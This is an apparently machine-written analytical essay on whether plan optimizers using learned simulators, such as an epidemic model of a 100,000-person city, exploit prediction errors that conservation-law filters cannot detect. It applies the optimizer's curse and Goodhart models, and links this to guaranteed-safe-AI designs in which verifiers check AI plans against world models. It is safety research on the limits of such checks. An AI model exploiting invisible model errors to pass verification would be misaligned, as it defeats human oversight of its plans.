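# Do optimizers find the simulator errors that structural checks cannot see?

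## What does the claim say, and how much of it is true by definition?

A world model, also called a simulator, predicts what will happen if someone carries out a given plan. Public health agencies use such models to compare school closures with vaccination drives, biologists use them to decide which variant of a protein to make, and central banks use them to compare paths for interest rates. For most of the history of these models, people wrote them by hand as systems of equations. A growing number are neural networks that learned to predict from data or from the output of a slower simulator. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the safety literature, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned one rests on assumptions about its data and about how well it generalizes.

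When a simulator answers in seconds, an optimizer (here, any search procedure) can use it to compare many plans and keep those with the highest predicted reward. The reward is a number that scores the outcome. A plan can rank highest because it is good or because the simulator predicts too high a reward for it, a risk that Wang and colleagues mention on their first page. A plan's overstatement is its predicted reward minus the reward it would earn in reality. A simulator error is exploitable if it raises the predicted reward of some plan that the optimizer can reach.

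Some simulator errors can be caught without knowing the true outcome, because some facts hold whatever the plan: totals add up, matter does not vanish, and patient counts are never negative. A structural constraint is a condition of this kind, and a filter is a rule that rejects a plan when its prediction breaks a structural constraint by more than a set tolerance. The claim is that an optimizer whose plans must pass such a filter tends to settle on plans whose predicted success depends on errors that no structural constraint can detect. Part of this follows from the definitions, but the rest is a claim about how particular simulators fail, and it could be false.

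### A city of 100,000

Take a learned simulator of an epidemic in a city of 100,000 people. For each day it outputs three counts: S, the people still susceptible, I, the people currently infectious, and R, the people who have recovered or died. A plan is a schedule of closures, saying which schools, workplaces and venues shut and when. The reward is minus the number of people who have caught the disease by the end of the season. (A real planner would also subtract the cost of the closures; leaving it out changes nothing below.)

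Suppose a plan would really lead to 20,000 infections. By the end nobody is infectious, so the true final state is S = 80,000, I = 0, R = 20,000. The simulator predicts 12,000 infections, which is 8,000 too few. This error could have two quite different causes.

The simulator might lose people. If it predicts a final state of S = 80,000, I = 0, R = 12,000, the total is 92,000, which is 8,000 residents too few, so the filter rejects the plan.

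The simulator might instead overstate how faithfully residents comply with closures. It then predicts too few contacts and therefore too few infections, with a final state of S = 88,000, I = 0, R = 12,000. The plan passes the checks because the counts add up to 100,000, none is negative, and no recovered person has become susceptible again. The city's hospitals then receive patients from 8,000 infections that nobody planned for.

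Existing simulators are open to each of these failures. *Graph Neural Network Surrogates to leverage Mechanistic Expert Knowledge*, a 2024 paper on fast stand-ins for epidemic models, describes a network that learns entirely from simulated data and does not explicitly impose conservation of the population, so nothing in its design stops people from vanishing. *ABM-UDE* (Murgai, Utkarsh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the standard equations for the flow of people between seven compartments and uses a neural network only for the contact rate, which closures and compliance change. Anyone who leaves one compartment enters another, so the total population stays constant whatever contact rate the network produces. A population filter would therefore accept every plan run through this simulator, including those for which the contact rate was badly wrong.

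Murgai and colleagues trained their simulator in four ways. All four versions conserve the population, but the worst has more than four times the mean squared error of the best. The researchers want health departments to run thousands of "what-if" scenarios a night and search them for policies that keep intensive care below 75 percent occupancy. So far they have tested the simulator on one scenario with a fixed intervention, which doesn't show how it would behave in such a search.

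### Why verified AI plans raise the question

The same problem arises in a proposal for controlling powerful AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term guaranteed safe AI for a family of designs with three parts: a world model, a safety specification that states which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof of safety or at least a bound on the probability of failure. In the city example, an AI system would propose the closure schedule, the specification might require fewer than 15,000 infections, and the verifier would establish that the schedule meets this requirement. But the guarantee applies only to outcomes in the world model. If the model predicted 12,000 infections and 20,000 actually occurred, the schedule would fail the requirement despite a valid proof.

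Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this. They rank world models from 0 (no model) to 5, and a trained black-box simulator gets a 1. Engineers can write an adequate model by hand for an aircraft controller. They doubt that this is possible for human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, where a machine would have to learn the model or generate it some other way. They also estimate how model error accumulates. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a plan verified over n steps should hold with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 90 percent for ε = 0.001 and 100 steps. The arithmetic is correct if ε bounds the model's error on the plan in question. An error rate measured on ordinary plans doesn't provide that bound if an optimizer picked this plan because the model errs on it.

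A better answer in the same paper is for the world model to allow a range of compliance levels, say 40 to 90 percent, instead of predicting a single one. The verifier must then check the plan against every level in the range. If the true level lies inside the range, a plan can no longer benefit from overstated compliance. It is hard to find a range that surely contains the true level and is still narrow enough for some useful plan to pass.

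The essay *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) argues that the model will nearly always have to cover people. A world model that vetoes harmful AI actions must forecast the human social world as well as the physical one, because unforeseen consequences occur in both. The model can rely on known laws for the physical part. Worden argues that social theories offer no equivalent because the limits within which they apply are fuzzy, they do not explain large amounts of data from a few concise assumptions, and they usually do not claim to predict behaviour at all. This is an argument rather than an experiment, but the epidemic example supports it, since no law fixes how many parents keep their children at home, even though the headcount is exact.

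Even the laws that social and biological simulators do have are weaker than they look. Some hold only if the plan leaves the simulator's parameters alone. With a constant transmission rate β and recovery rate γ, the textbook epidemic equations (with S and I as fractions of the population) keep S + I − (γ/β) ln S constant throughout an outbreak. Checking this quantity would be a far stricter test than checking that the total population stays fixed, but closures work by changing β, so the quantity stops being constant exactly when there is a plan to evaluate. Other laws hold only over a limited span. *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Rama, Santin and colleagues, 2025) derives the fixed total population by adding up the three epidemic equations, and notes that they leave out births and unrelated deaths because an epidemic is short. A city's total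 population also changes if students go home when the university closes.

A true conservation law can also appear to fail when a model tracks only part of a system, because unmonitored flows upset the balance. *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* (Attari, Fan and Royset, 2026) tested 312 candidate conservation equations on sensor data from the Sacramento road network. Only 62 held well enough to use, even though an average imbalance of up to 10 percent of the flow was acceptable. A cell simulator that follows some hundreds of molecules out of many thousands has a similar problem, since the molecules it tracks keep turning into ones it does not. Averaging also makes some laws fail. *Only Linear Constraints Survive Coarse-Graining* (2026), a study of turbulent flow, found that constraints that are simple sums still hold in a coarser description, while the energy balance,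 which involves squares, no longer balances. Nearly all models of cities and economies are coarse descriptions, so the constraints left for a filter to check are mostly sums.

### Visible and invisible error

Write the true outcome of a plan as a list of numbers x, and the prediction as x + e, where e is the error. The structural constraints are equations c(x) = 0 that every true outcome satisfies. The filter has no access to x. It computes c(x + e), and for a small error

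c(x + e) ≈ c(x) + Je = Je,

where J, the Jacobian, is the table of rates at which each constraint changes with each predicted quantity. The result of the check therefore depends on the error only through Je. An error with Je = 0 leaves every checked constraint satisfied, and is invisible.

For the headcount, c = S + I + R − N and J is the row (1, 1, 1), so Je is the sum of the errors in the three counts. Because the constraint is linear, the formula is exact for errors of any size. Losing 8,000 people gives the error (0, 0, −8,000), with Je = −8,000. Overstating compliance gives (8,000, 0, −8,000), with Je = 0. The headcount cannot detect any mistake that puts people in the wrong compartment without changing the total.

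Most errors have both a visible and an invisible part. Attari and colleagues, working on traffic, separate the two with a standard method from linear algebra. The visible part is Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Je, and the rest is invisible. For the 8,000 lost people, the visible part is −2,667 in each of the three counts and the invisible part is (2,667, 2,667, −5,333). An error that the filter catches can therefore still have an invisible part, which matters to anyone who repairs predictions instead of rejecting them. Subtracting the visible part gives S = 82,667, I = 2,667, R = 14,667, which adds up to 100,000 (give or take rounding) and implies 17,333 infections. The prediction is now consistent but still undercounts infections by 2,667. Mango and Katende (2025), in *A Frobenius-Optimal Projection for Enforcing Linear Conservation in Learned Dynamical Models*, prove that this kind of projection, applied to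 a learned linear model itself, is the smallest change that restores a conserved total. In their three-state example, it leaves the rest of the dynamics almost unchanged, which is an advantage if the rest was right.

The share of a mixed error that counts as visible depends on how "smallest correction" is defined, although whether Je is zero does not. This affects any experiment that reports a percentage of invisible error. The formula above gives a change of one person the same weight in every compartment. A modeller could just as reasonably multiply all three counts by the same factor so that they add up to 100,000. This repair also satisfies the constraint exactly, but it gives 13,043 infections and leaves 6,957 of the original 8,000 in place instead of 2,667.

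Real filters also have tolerances, because even ordinary predictions seldom add up exactly. Rama and colleagues did not force their network to conserve the population, and they checked its predicted totals against the known total. The average discrepancy was 0.00024 of the population and the largest was about 0.020, which in the city means 24 people on average and about 2,000 at worst. A filter that never rejected this network's normal output would need a tolerance of about 2,000. An optimizer could then gain up to 2,000 infections' worth of predicted reward just from people missing from the predicted total. A tolerance of 100 would prevent most of that gain, but it would also reject some plans on which the network was working normally.

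An inequality detects an error only when the error is large enough to carry the prediction past a boundary. The rule that no count may be negative cannot flag a prediction of 12,000 infections, or of 500, so it only limits how large an overstatement can be. A better inequality lowers that limit. If 3,000 people had already caught the disease when the plan began, no valid prediction can end below 3,000, and the most that any error can add to this plan is 17,000.

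With nonlinear constraints, Je = 0 holds only to first order, so a large error can show up even when a small one in the same direction would not. Consider two quantities that must satisfy a² + b² = 1, with the truth at a = 1, b = 0. An error of 0.1 in b changes the constraint by 0.01, and an error of 0.5 changes it by 0.25. Curvature therefore helps the filter catch some large errors, which are the ones a search would favor most. But every point on the circle satisfies the equation, so a prediction can still be wrong without violating the constraint. The size of an error is also a poor guide to its visibility. *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent* (2026) reports that neural models of electrical grids, whose balance equations are nonlinear, can have small voltage errors and still break the power balance by a noticeable amount.

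### One trivial claim and three substantive ones

If the constraints are linear and the tolerance is zero, every plan that the filter accepts has Je = 0, so any overstatement that remains among accepted plans comes from invisible error. This is true by definition, whether a plan was chosen at random, written by a committee, or selected as the best of ten million simulator runs. It would also be true if the remaining overstatement were 8 infections instead of 8,000. We therefore can't learn anything about optimizers from a study that reports only that the surviving errors were invisible to the filter.

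One substantive claim is concentration, meaning that invisible error accounts for a larger share of the overstatement in plans from a filtered search than in plans from an unfiltered one. With an exact filter, this is almost true by definition, because the filtered share is always 100 percent and is therefore larger whenever the unfiltered search exploited any visible error. With a filter that has a tolerance, the claim can be false. Suppose the unfiltered winner overstates by 12,000 infections, 9,000 from compliance and 3,000 from lost people, so the invisible share is 75 percent. A filter with a tolerance of 2,000 rejects it, and the best plan that passes overstates by 2,000 from compliance and 1,900 from lost people, which lowers the invisible share to 51 percent. This could easily happen if both kinds of error are worst on the same plans, for instance on extreme closures unlike anything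 in the training data. Rejecting plans that lose too many people would then also remove plans with large compliance errors, even though the headcount cannot detect those errors directly. A model of selection can predict when this will happen.

Another claim is that turning on the filter hardly reduces total overstatement. This claim matters most to anyone deciding whether to trust a filtered search. The filter would be nearly worthless if it cut overstatement from 12,000 to 11,500 and would nearly solve the problem if it cut it to 500, but with an exact filter the invisible share would be 100 percent in both cases.

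A further claim is that stronger search, meaning more plans compared or more rounds of improvement, makes both of these worse. This effect has to be measured, even though it sounds almost self-evident, and it may vary from one simulator to the next. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) argues in general terms that optimization concentrates on plans for which the learned error is favourable, whichever optimizer is used. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) reports that planning for longer with a standard method made the model more confident and the plan worse. But *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners of different kinds and found them over-optimistic by nearly the same amount.

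### Why counting dimensions does not settle it

Counting the directions in which a prediction can be wrong does not prove the substantive claim that most exploitable error is invisible to the headcount. Over 90 days the epidemic simulator outputs 270 numbers, and the headcount gives 90 equations, one for each day. That leaves 180 directions, two thirds of the total, in which a prediction can be wrong without the headcount revealing it.

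The count is right, but the conclusion does not follow, because an error matters for optimization only if it raises the reward the simulator predicts. Suppose the simulator reports 5,000 people as still infectious when they have recovered. Structural checks would miss this error, but it does not change the reward, which counts both groups as having caught the disease. To first order, the simulator overstates the reward by g·e, where e lists the errors in the predicted numbers and g lists how much the reward changes with each number. The overstatement therefore depends on the direction of g relative to the errors.

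Whether an optimizer gains from an error can depend on a single line of code. The number of people ever infected can be computed as I + R or as N − S, and the two formulas give the same result for every prediction that adds up. For the prediction that lost 8,000 people, I + R gives 12,000 infections, so an optimizer benefits from the error. N − S gives the correct number, 20,000, so an optimizer gains nothing. The filter rejects the plan whichever formula is used.

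The plan must also be able to produce the error. In the simulator that Murgai and colleagues built, errors of the learned network enter through one number at each moment, the contact rate, which has an upper and a lower limit. The simulator's predictions therefore cannot vary freely in the directions that the headcount leaves open. A schedule of closures can exploit an error there only by steering the epidemic into conditions for which the network's contact rate is too low. If the network underestimated contacts in a way that lowered predicted infections by the same number for every schedule, the error would not affect which schedule a search chose. The simulator would still overstate how well the chosen schedule performs, but selection would not have caused the overstatement.

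The Sacramento traffic study shows how much a dimension count explains in real data. Attari and colleagues predicted the flow on 318 road links and enforced their 62 conservation equations exactly, which leaves 256 unconstrained directions, or 80.5 percent of the total. They then computed the gradient of the training loss with respect to the forecast and found that 92.3 percent of its squared length lay in the unconstrained directions. Most of that figure follows from the dimension count, since a gradient with no preferred direction would have put about 80.5 percent there. The effect of enforcement on accuracy is more informative. The average violation fell from 122 vehicles an hour to practically zero, but the average prediction error fell only from 267.2 to 263.7, a little over one percent, so a simulator can become perfectly consistent and remain almost as inaccurate as before. These were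 ordinary forecasts, and nobody was searching for a plan that would look good, so the study shows that errors the structural checks miss can be large, but not whether an optimizer would find them.

### Three places to put a filter

The filter's place in the process also matters. People can apply it to plans drawn at random, to the winners of a search that ran without it, or inside the search, so that the optimizer discards each failing plan and keeps looking. An example with four plans for the city and invented numbers shows the difference.

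| Plan | True infections | Predicted infections | Predicted population | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18,000 | 17,500 | 100,000 | 500 |
| B | 20,000 | 12,000 | 92,000 | 8,000 |
| C | 21,000 | 13,000 | 100,000 | 8,000 |
| D | 19,000 | 19,200 | 100,000 | −200 |

The filter helps on random plans. The average overstatement of all four plans is 4,075, and it falls to 2,767 after the filter removes B. Someone who validated the filter this way would report that it cuts overstatement by about a third.

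An unfiltered search picks B. The filter then correctly rejects B, which shows that the search was exploiting the simulator's loss of people, but this leaves the city without a plan. If officials try the next-best plans in order until one passes, they have unintentionally made the filter part of the search.

When the filter is applied inside the search, it discards B and the optimizer chooses C. The predicted population is now right, but the overstatement is still 8,000, the same as without the filter, even though the filter removed a third of the overstatement from random plans. C causes 21,000 infections, which is more than B would have caused and 3,000 more than plan A, the best of the four.

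But this result depends on plan C. If the simulator had been right about compliance under C and predicted 21,000, the same filtered search would have chosen A, and the overstatement would have dropped from 8,000 to 500. The simulator and its set of possible plans determine whether plans like C exist, whether an optimizer can reach them, and whether the simulator overstates their results as much as it does for the plans the filter rejects. A test of the claim has to run the same search twice with equal effort, once with the filter inside the search and once without it, and then find out what the chosen plans do in reality.

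## What does selection do to errors once the visible ones are filtered out?

Whether a search ends on a plan like C, with the right headcount and the wrong number of infections, depends on how selection acts on errors. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a decision theory paper, shows that a person who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest estimate should expect the chosen option to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average.

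Suppose there are three options, each worth zero, and the estimate of each one's value is off by a random amount drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A single estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With 30 options, the average gap is about 2.

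The effect doesn't depend on the bell curve. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and that estimate is right on average. So the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the best option's true value, which is at least as high as the chosen option's true value. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for decisions fitted to data, using Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages.

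The claim about filtered searches adds a filter to this argument. Its premises are:

1. A simulator's errors differ from plan to plan.
2. The search keeps the plan with the highest predicted reward, and that plan tends to have an error in its favour.
3. Visible and invisible errors can both raise the predicted reward.
4. The filter limits a plan's visible error and does nothing to its invisible error.

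If all four premises hold, the error that favours the winner of a filtered search should be mostly invisible. The premises don't determine how large that error will be, and each of them can fail.

### A model with two kinds of error

Suppose the simulator overstates each plan's reward by a·v + b·u, where v is the plan's visible error, u is its invisible error, and the weights a and b set how much each error adds to the predicted reward. Across plans, v and u are independent and standard normal. All plans have the same true reward. The search draws plans at random and keeps the one with the highest prediction, and the filter accepts a plan only if v lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

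In the city of 100,000, v is the number of people missing from the predicted total and u is the undercount of infections from overstated compliance, both in thousands. The filter allows a discrepancy of 500 people. This example uses a = b = 1 and 10,000 plans.

Without the filter, the overstatement is the sum of two independent standard normals, which has a standard deviation of √2 = 1.414. The winner's average overstatement is this standard deviation times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. No simple exact formula exists for that maximum, so *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen ways to compute it. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴ for n up to 100 million. For n = 10,000, ln ln n is 2.220, the bracket is 1.401,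 and its fourth power is 3.86. Numerically integrating the exact expression in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives 3.85. The winner's overstatement therefore averages 1.414 × 3.85 = 5.4. By symmetry, the visible and invisible errors each contribute an average of 2.7.

The filter passes 38.3 percent of plans, the share of standard normal values that fall within 0.5 of zero, leaving the search with 3,829 plans. Among these, v has a variance of only 0.081, so v + u has a standard deviation of √1.081 = 1.04. The highest of 3,829 standard normal draws averages 3.61, so the highest v + u averages about 1.04 × 3.61 = 3.75. This estimate is slightly too high because the filter removes the tails of v's distribution. The exact integral gives 3.74.

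For a plan with total overstatement t, the density of the visible part v inside the band is proportional to exp(tv − v²). At the winner's t of 3.74, v averages 0.24, so about 7 percent of the winner's overstatement is visible and the remaining 3.50 is invisible.

The filter reduces the total error but increases the invisible part. The overstatement drops by 31 percent, from 5.4 to 3.7, while the invisible error rises from 2.7 to 3.5 and its share of the total from 50 to 93 percent. The invisible error grows because an unfiltered winner needs large errors of both kinds, and few plans have both. A filtered search can pick one of the plans with the most extreme u. In the city, predicted infections would be off by 3,700 instead of 5,400, but the undercount from overstated compliance would grow from 2,700 to 3,500. An analyst who audited only the compliance assumptions would conclude that the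 filter had made the predictions worse.

Part of the improvement comes from the filter leaving fewer plans to choose from, which reduces overstatement regardless of the kind of error removed. If the search continued until 10,000 plans had passed the filter (about 26,000 proposals), the winner's overstatement would be 4.0 instead of 3.7.

### Bigger searches and more ways to be wrong

The same steps give the results for other search sizes, and for a simulator with ten independent directions of error that all raise the score equally but only one of which structural checks can detect.

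| Plans proposed | Error directions | Unfiltered | Filtered | Reduction | Visible share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 visible, 1 invisible | 2.2 | 1.0 | 55% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 1 visible, 1 invisible | 5.4 | 3.7 | 31% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 visible, 1 invisible | 6.9 | 4.8 | 30% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 1 visible, 9 invisible | 12.2 | 10.9 | 11% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 visible, 9 invisible | 15.4 | 14.1 | 8% | 1% |

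With a million plans, the highest standard normal draw averages 4.86, so the unfiltered winner overstates by 1.414 × 4.86 = 6.9. The filter leaves about 383,000 plans, and the best of these overstates by 4.8, of which 0.29 comes from visible error. A search a hundred times larger therefore adds only about 1.1 to the filtered overstatement. The highest draw grows very slowly, roughly like √(2 ln n).

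The filter helps small searches more, because removing six of ten plans leaves few to choose from, while removing 60 percent of a million plans hardly matters. As the search grows, the reduction in the two-error case falls towards a limit of 29 percent, because removing one of two equal variances lowers the combined standard deviation from √2 to 1, in units of one error's standard deviation. Stronger search makes the filter less useful in this model, as the claim says, but most of that decline occurs within the first ten thousand plans.

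With ten directions, the unfiltered standard deviation is √10 = 3.16, so the winner overstates by 3.16 × 3.85 = 12.2. The filter leaves nine of the variances at 1 and reduces the tenth to 0.081, which lowers the standard deviation to √9.081 = 3.01 and the overstatement to 3.01 × 3.61 = 10.9. More than half of this small reduction comes from having fewer candidates, because with 10,000 accepted plans the winner would overstate by 11.6, 5 percent less than without the filter.

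With a tight tolerance and equal numbers of accepted plans, the fraction of the overstatement that remains after filtering is the square root of the share of reward-affecting variance that the constraints don't cover. The constraints would therefore have to cover three quarters of that variance to halve the overstatement.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyses a related case, in which answers are either right or wrong. A system generates many answers, discards those a verifier rejects, and submits one of the rest. Suppose 10 percent of answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 9 correct and 18 wrong. A system that submits a random accepted answer can't be right more than a third of the time, however many answers it generates. If it submits the highest-scoring accepted answer, its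 accuracy depends on what share of the top-scoring answers are correct, which can be higher or lower than a third. An optimizer in a simulator always picks the highest-scoring plan. In the model above, the score of a randomly chosen accepted plan has no error on average, while the winner's score is 3.7 too high.

### When one cause produces both errors

Visible and invisible errors may be related, although they are unrelated in the model so far. For example, a closure schedule unlike anything in the training data could cause a network both to lose people and to get compliance wrong. Let ρ be the correlation between v and u. Then u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²)·z, where z is a standard normal independent of v. If the filter forces v close to zero, the remaining u has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.44 at ρ = 0.9.

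Correlation also makes the unfiltered search worse, because plans with two favourable errors become more common. At ρ = 0.9 the standard deviation of v + u is √3.8 = 1.95, and the best of 10,000 plans overstates by 7.5. With the filter, the overstatement is 1.9v + 0.44z, where v must lie inside the band. Its highest value, found by numerical integration, is 2.2, of which 0.43 is visible. The filter therefore removes 71 percent of the overstatement and cuts the invisible error from 3.75 to 1.75, even though no constraint measures the invisible error.

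Moderate correlation gives less protection. At ρ = 0.5 the overstatement falls from 6.7 to 3.4. At ρ = −0.5, where plans that lose people tend to understate compliance, it falls only from 3.9 to 3.2. The standard deviation of u doesn't halve until ρ reaches 0.87.

When two errors have equal variance, correlation between them changes the size of the unfiltered winner's overstatement but not how it divides between them. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the share of a selected total that comes from one of its two normally distributed parts. The share is (p + c)/(p + q + 2c), where p is that part's variance, q is the other part's variance, and c is their covariance. They apply the formula to a goal and an error, but the algebra is the same for two errors. When p = q, the share is one half whatever c is.

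Evidence on the size of ρ in real simulators is indirect. *NeuroForge* (Jabbary and Ghanavati, 2026) tested neural networks that predict airflow around aircraft wing sections, comparing how badly each prediction broke the flow equations with its true error. The rank correlation was 0.61 for the strongest model, about 0.40 for a weaker one and 0.85 for a third, whose errors varied so widely that they were easy to rank. If these correlations were ρ, they would leave 79, 92 and 53 percent of the standard deviation of u. Treating them as ρ is generous to the checks, because the correlations relate the sizes of violations and errors and ignore whether an error would raise or lower a reward.

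No one had searched for designs that these networks overrate, either. Checking the flow equations can miss an error that such a search might find. A uniform stream of air, as if the wing weren't there, satisfies the monitored equations exactly, while the reference solution on the grid that Jabbary and Ghanavati used does not. When they applied a learned correction repeatedly, the violation of the equations rose from 0.11 to 0.62 while the error in the predicted velocity fell. A correlation between violation and error that holds across ordinary predictions can therefore reverse when a procedure repeatedly changes the predictions.

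In other systems, violations track error even more loosely or more closely. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) describes neural simulators that follow the motion of objects approximately while their energy fluctuates thousands of times more than it should, so a filter on energy would reject many usable predictions. In *Variationally correct physics-informed operator learning for nonlinear partial differential equations* (2026), the violation tracks the true error closely. Once the researchers subtracted a known floor, the typical ratio of violation to error was between 0.86 and 1.48 on every benchmark. But the equations being checked there determine the whole solution, which leaves hardly any room for errors the check can't detect, whereas a headcount determines very little about an epidemic.

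In the model, a filter with a tolerance can also lower the invisible share, as in the earlier example where it fell from 75 to 51 percent, but only if the invisible error grows faster than the visible one as plans become more extreme. If ρ = 1 and both errors grow in proportion, the filter shrinks both by the same factor and the share doesn't change. In the example, the number of lost people fell from 3,000 to 1,900 and the compliance error from 9,000 to 2,000, which is consistent with the compliance error growing with roughly the cube of the number of lost people.

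### Which errors raise the reward

The weights a and b matter as much as the correlation. If only visible errors raise a plan's score (a = 1, b = 0), filtering a search over 10,000 plans cuts the overstatement from 3.85 to at most 0.5, the tolerance, which essentially solves the problem. If only invisible errors raise the score (a = 0, b = 1), filtering cuts the overstatement from 3.85 to 3.6, entirely because it leaves fewer candidates. The filter rejects the same 62 percent of plans in both cases.

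In intermediate cases, two simulators can overstate by the same amount before filtering but by quite different amounts after it. With a = 3 and b = 1, the unfiltered winner overstates by 12.2, the same as with ten equal directions. The filter reduces this to 4.4, compared with 10.9 for the ten directions.

The designer of the reward has some control over a. If the simulator loses people only from the recovered count, switching the formula for infections from I + R to N − S lowers a from 1 to 0. The best of 10,000 unfiltered plans then overstates by 3.85, compared with 3.74 when the filter is used with the original formula. Changing the formula is therefore almost as effective as filtering here, and it doesn't require rejecting any plans.

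*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) includes a small planning experiment in which the effect of an error depended on its source. The planner had to steer around an obstacle and stay inside a square workspace. These are limits on the plan rather than structural constraints, but the same reasoning applies. When its estimates of the distance to the obstacle were noisy, the planner treated safe paths as unsafe and stopped short of the goal. When the distances were exact but its model of motion had the speed wrong by 80 percent, it planned a safe arc, but the path it actually followed clipped the obstacle and sometimes left the workspace. The exact checks gave false confidence because they were applied to a wrong prediction. The experiment used only five random seeds and one deliberately planted error, so it shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

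### Heavy tails

Normal distributions make extreme errors very rare, and that affected all the results above. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) relies on a well-known property of such distributions: when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, it is usually because one of them is extreme. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post on the same work, explains why normal errors behave differently. Each further step into the tail of a normal distribution reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last, so a large sum most likely comes from moderately large values of both quantities. In a heavy tail, the factor shrinks with each step, so a large sum is more likely to come from one extreme value.

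Without filtering, the winner's overstatement then comes almost entirely from visible errors or almost entirely from invisible ones, with even odds if the two error distributions have equal tails. If errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom instead of a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding a large x is about 1.10/x³, and the highest of n draws averages about 1.354 × (1.10n)^(1/3).

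If both errors have this tail, the simulator overstates the best of 10,000 unfiltered plans by about 38, because having two sources of extreme errors has about the same effect as doubling the number of draws. The filter passes 35 percent of plans, and the simulator overstates the best of those by about 21, almost all of it from errors the filter cannot detect.

Unequal tails matter more. A simulator might have a heavy-tailed visible error and a normal invisible one if it occasionally produces absurd totals but makes only modest mistakes about behaviour. In that case, the filter cuts the overstatement from about 30 to 3.7. If the tails are swapped, the overstatement falls only from 30 to 22, and it returns to 30 if the search continues until 10,000 plans have passed the filter. The filter causes almost no concentration here because nearly all of the overstatement was already invisible, so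 a filter can be useless without concentrating the error.

In the city, the error tail is bounded because predicted infections can't be negative, but a single wrong assumption about behaviour can still produce very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The model used to choose the algorithm underestimated how strongly tastes drift. They drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm and scored each one in this model and in the correct one. The two scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest score in the wrong model, 61,099, scored only 986 in the correct one, where the best version scored 56,539.

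The two models used the same equations with different values for one parameter, so both would have passed a check of any identity built into those equations. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn against treating such a simple example as compelling evidence, but it does show that a heavy-tailed error needn't come from a wildly malfunctioning network.

### When some plans really are better

Assuming that all plans are equally good is strange, because then it makes no difference which one the search picks, and only the forecast is affected. If true values differ, the search may also pick a plan because it is better, and the overstatement shrinks. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their original article, calculate the expected disappointment for three options with evenly spaced true values. It is 0.85 when the values are equal, 0.54 when neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of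 the estimation error, 0.21 at two and 0.07 at three. At a spacing of three, the person picks the best option 98 percent of the time. The original article gave 0.22 for a spacing of one because of a mistake in the simulation, so real differences reduce disappointment more slowly than it reported.

If true values in the model with two errors vary across plans with a standard deviation of 2, twice that of each error, and are independent of the errors, predicted reward has a variance of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The best of 10,000 predictions is then √6 × 3.85 = 9.4 above average. The errors contribute two sixths of the variance, so two sixths of that 9.4, or 3.1, is overstatement. With the filter, the variance is 5.08, the best prediction is 8.1, and the overstatement is 1.7, so the filter now removes 45 percent of the overstatement.

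The city gains much less than that figure suggests. The true value of the chosen plan rises only from 6.3 to 6.4, and the best plan in the whole set is worth 7.7. A filter that rejects six plans in ten also rejects many good ones whose predictions didn't add up. It can greatly reduce the error in the winner's estimate while barely reducing regret, the value lost by not picking the best option. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of how to correct for selection in experiments, shows that the right correction depends on which of the two the decision-maker cares about.

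Smith and Winkler's remedy for the curse is a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, by an amount that depends on how noisy the estimate is. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, notes that a separate article used the same kind of analysis a year later. Here the correct factor for the unfiltered search is 4/6, which turns the prediction of 9.4 into the true value of 6.3. This corrects the forecast but doesn't change which plan the search picks, because all predictions shrink by the same factor.

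Structural constraints can't supply that factor, because violations show how much v varies but give no information about u. An analyst who estimated the noise in filtered predictions from their remaining violations would find a variance of 0.081, shrink the winner's 8.1 by two percent, and predict about 8.0 for a plan worth 6.4.

All this assumes that the errors don't depend on how good a plan is. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives a counterexample in which a simulator that is perfect for the best plans still misleads a strong search. Suppose true values are standard normal, plans worth between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other plans have no error. An excellent plan is predicted to be worth 8 only if it really is, and about one plan in 10¹⁵ is that good. A mediocre plan needs an error of a little over 7, or about 3.5 standard deviations, which happens thousands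 of times among a hundred million plans. A strong search therefore almost always picks a plan worth less than 1, although the best of a hundred million is worth about 5.7. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if bad plans have the heaviest-tailed errors, stronger selection can drive the true value down without limit, even when the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality.

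### Conditions for and against the claim

The concentration of errors among the invisible ones is the more robust part of the claim. It appears in the model whenever both kinds of error raise the score and the filter is tight, even at a correlation of 0.9. It fails if invisible errors don't raise the score, if they already dominated the unfiltered search, or if a shared cause makes them grow faster than the visible ones.

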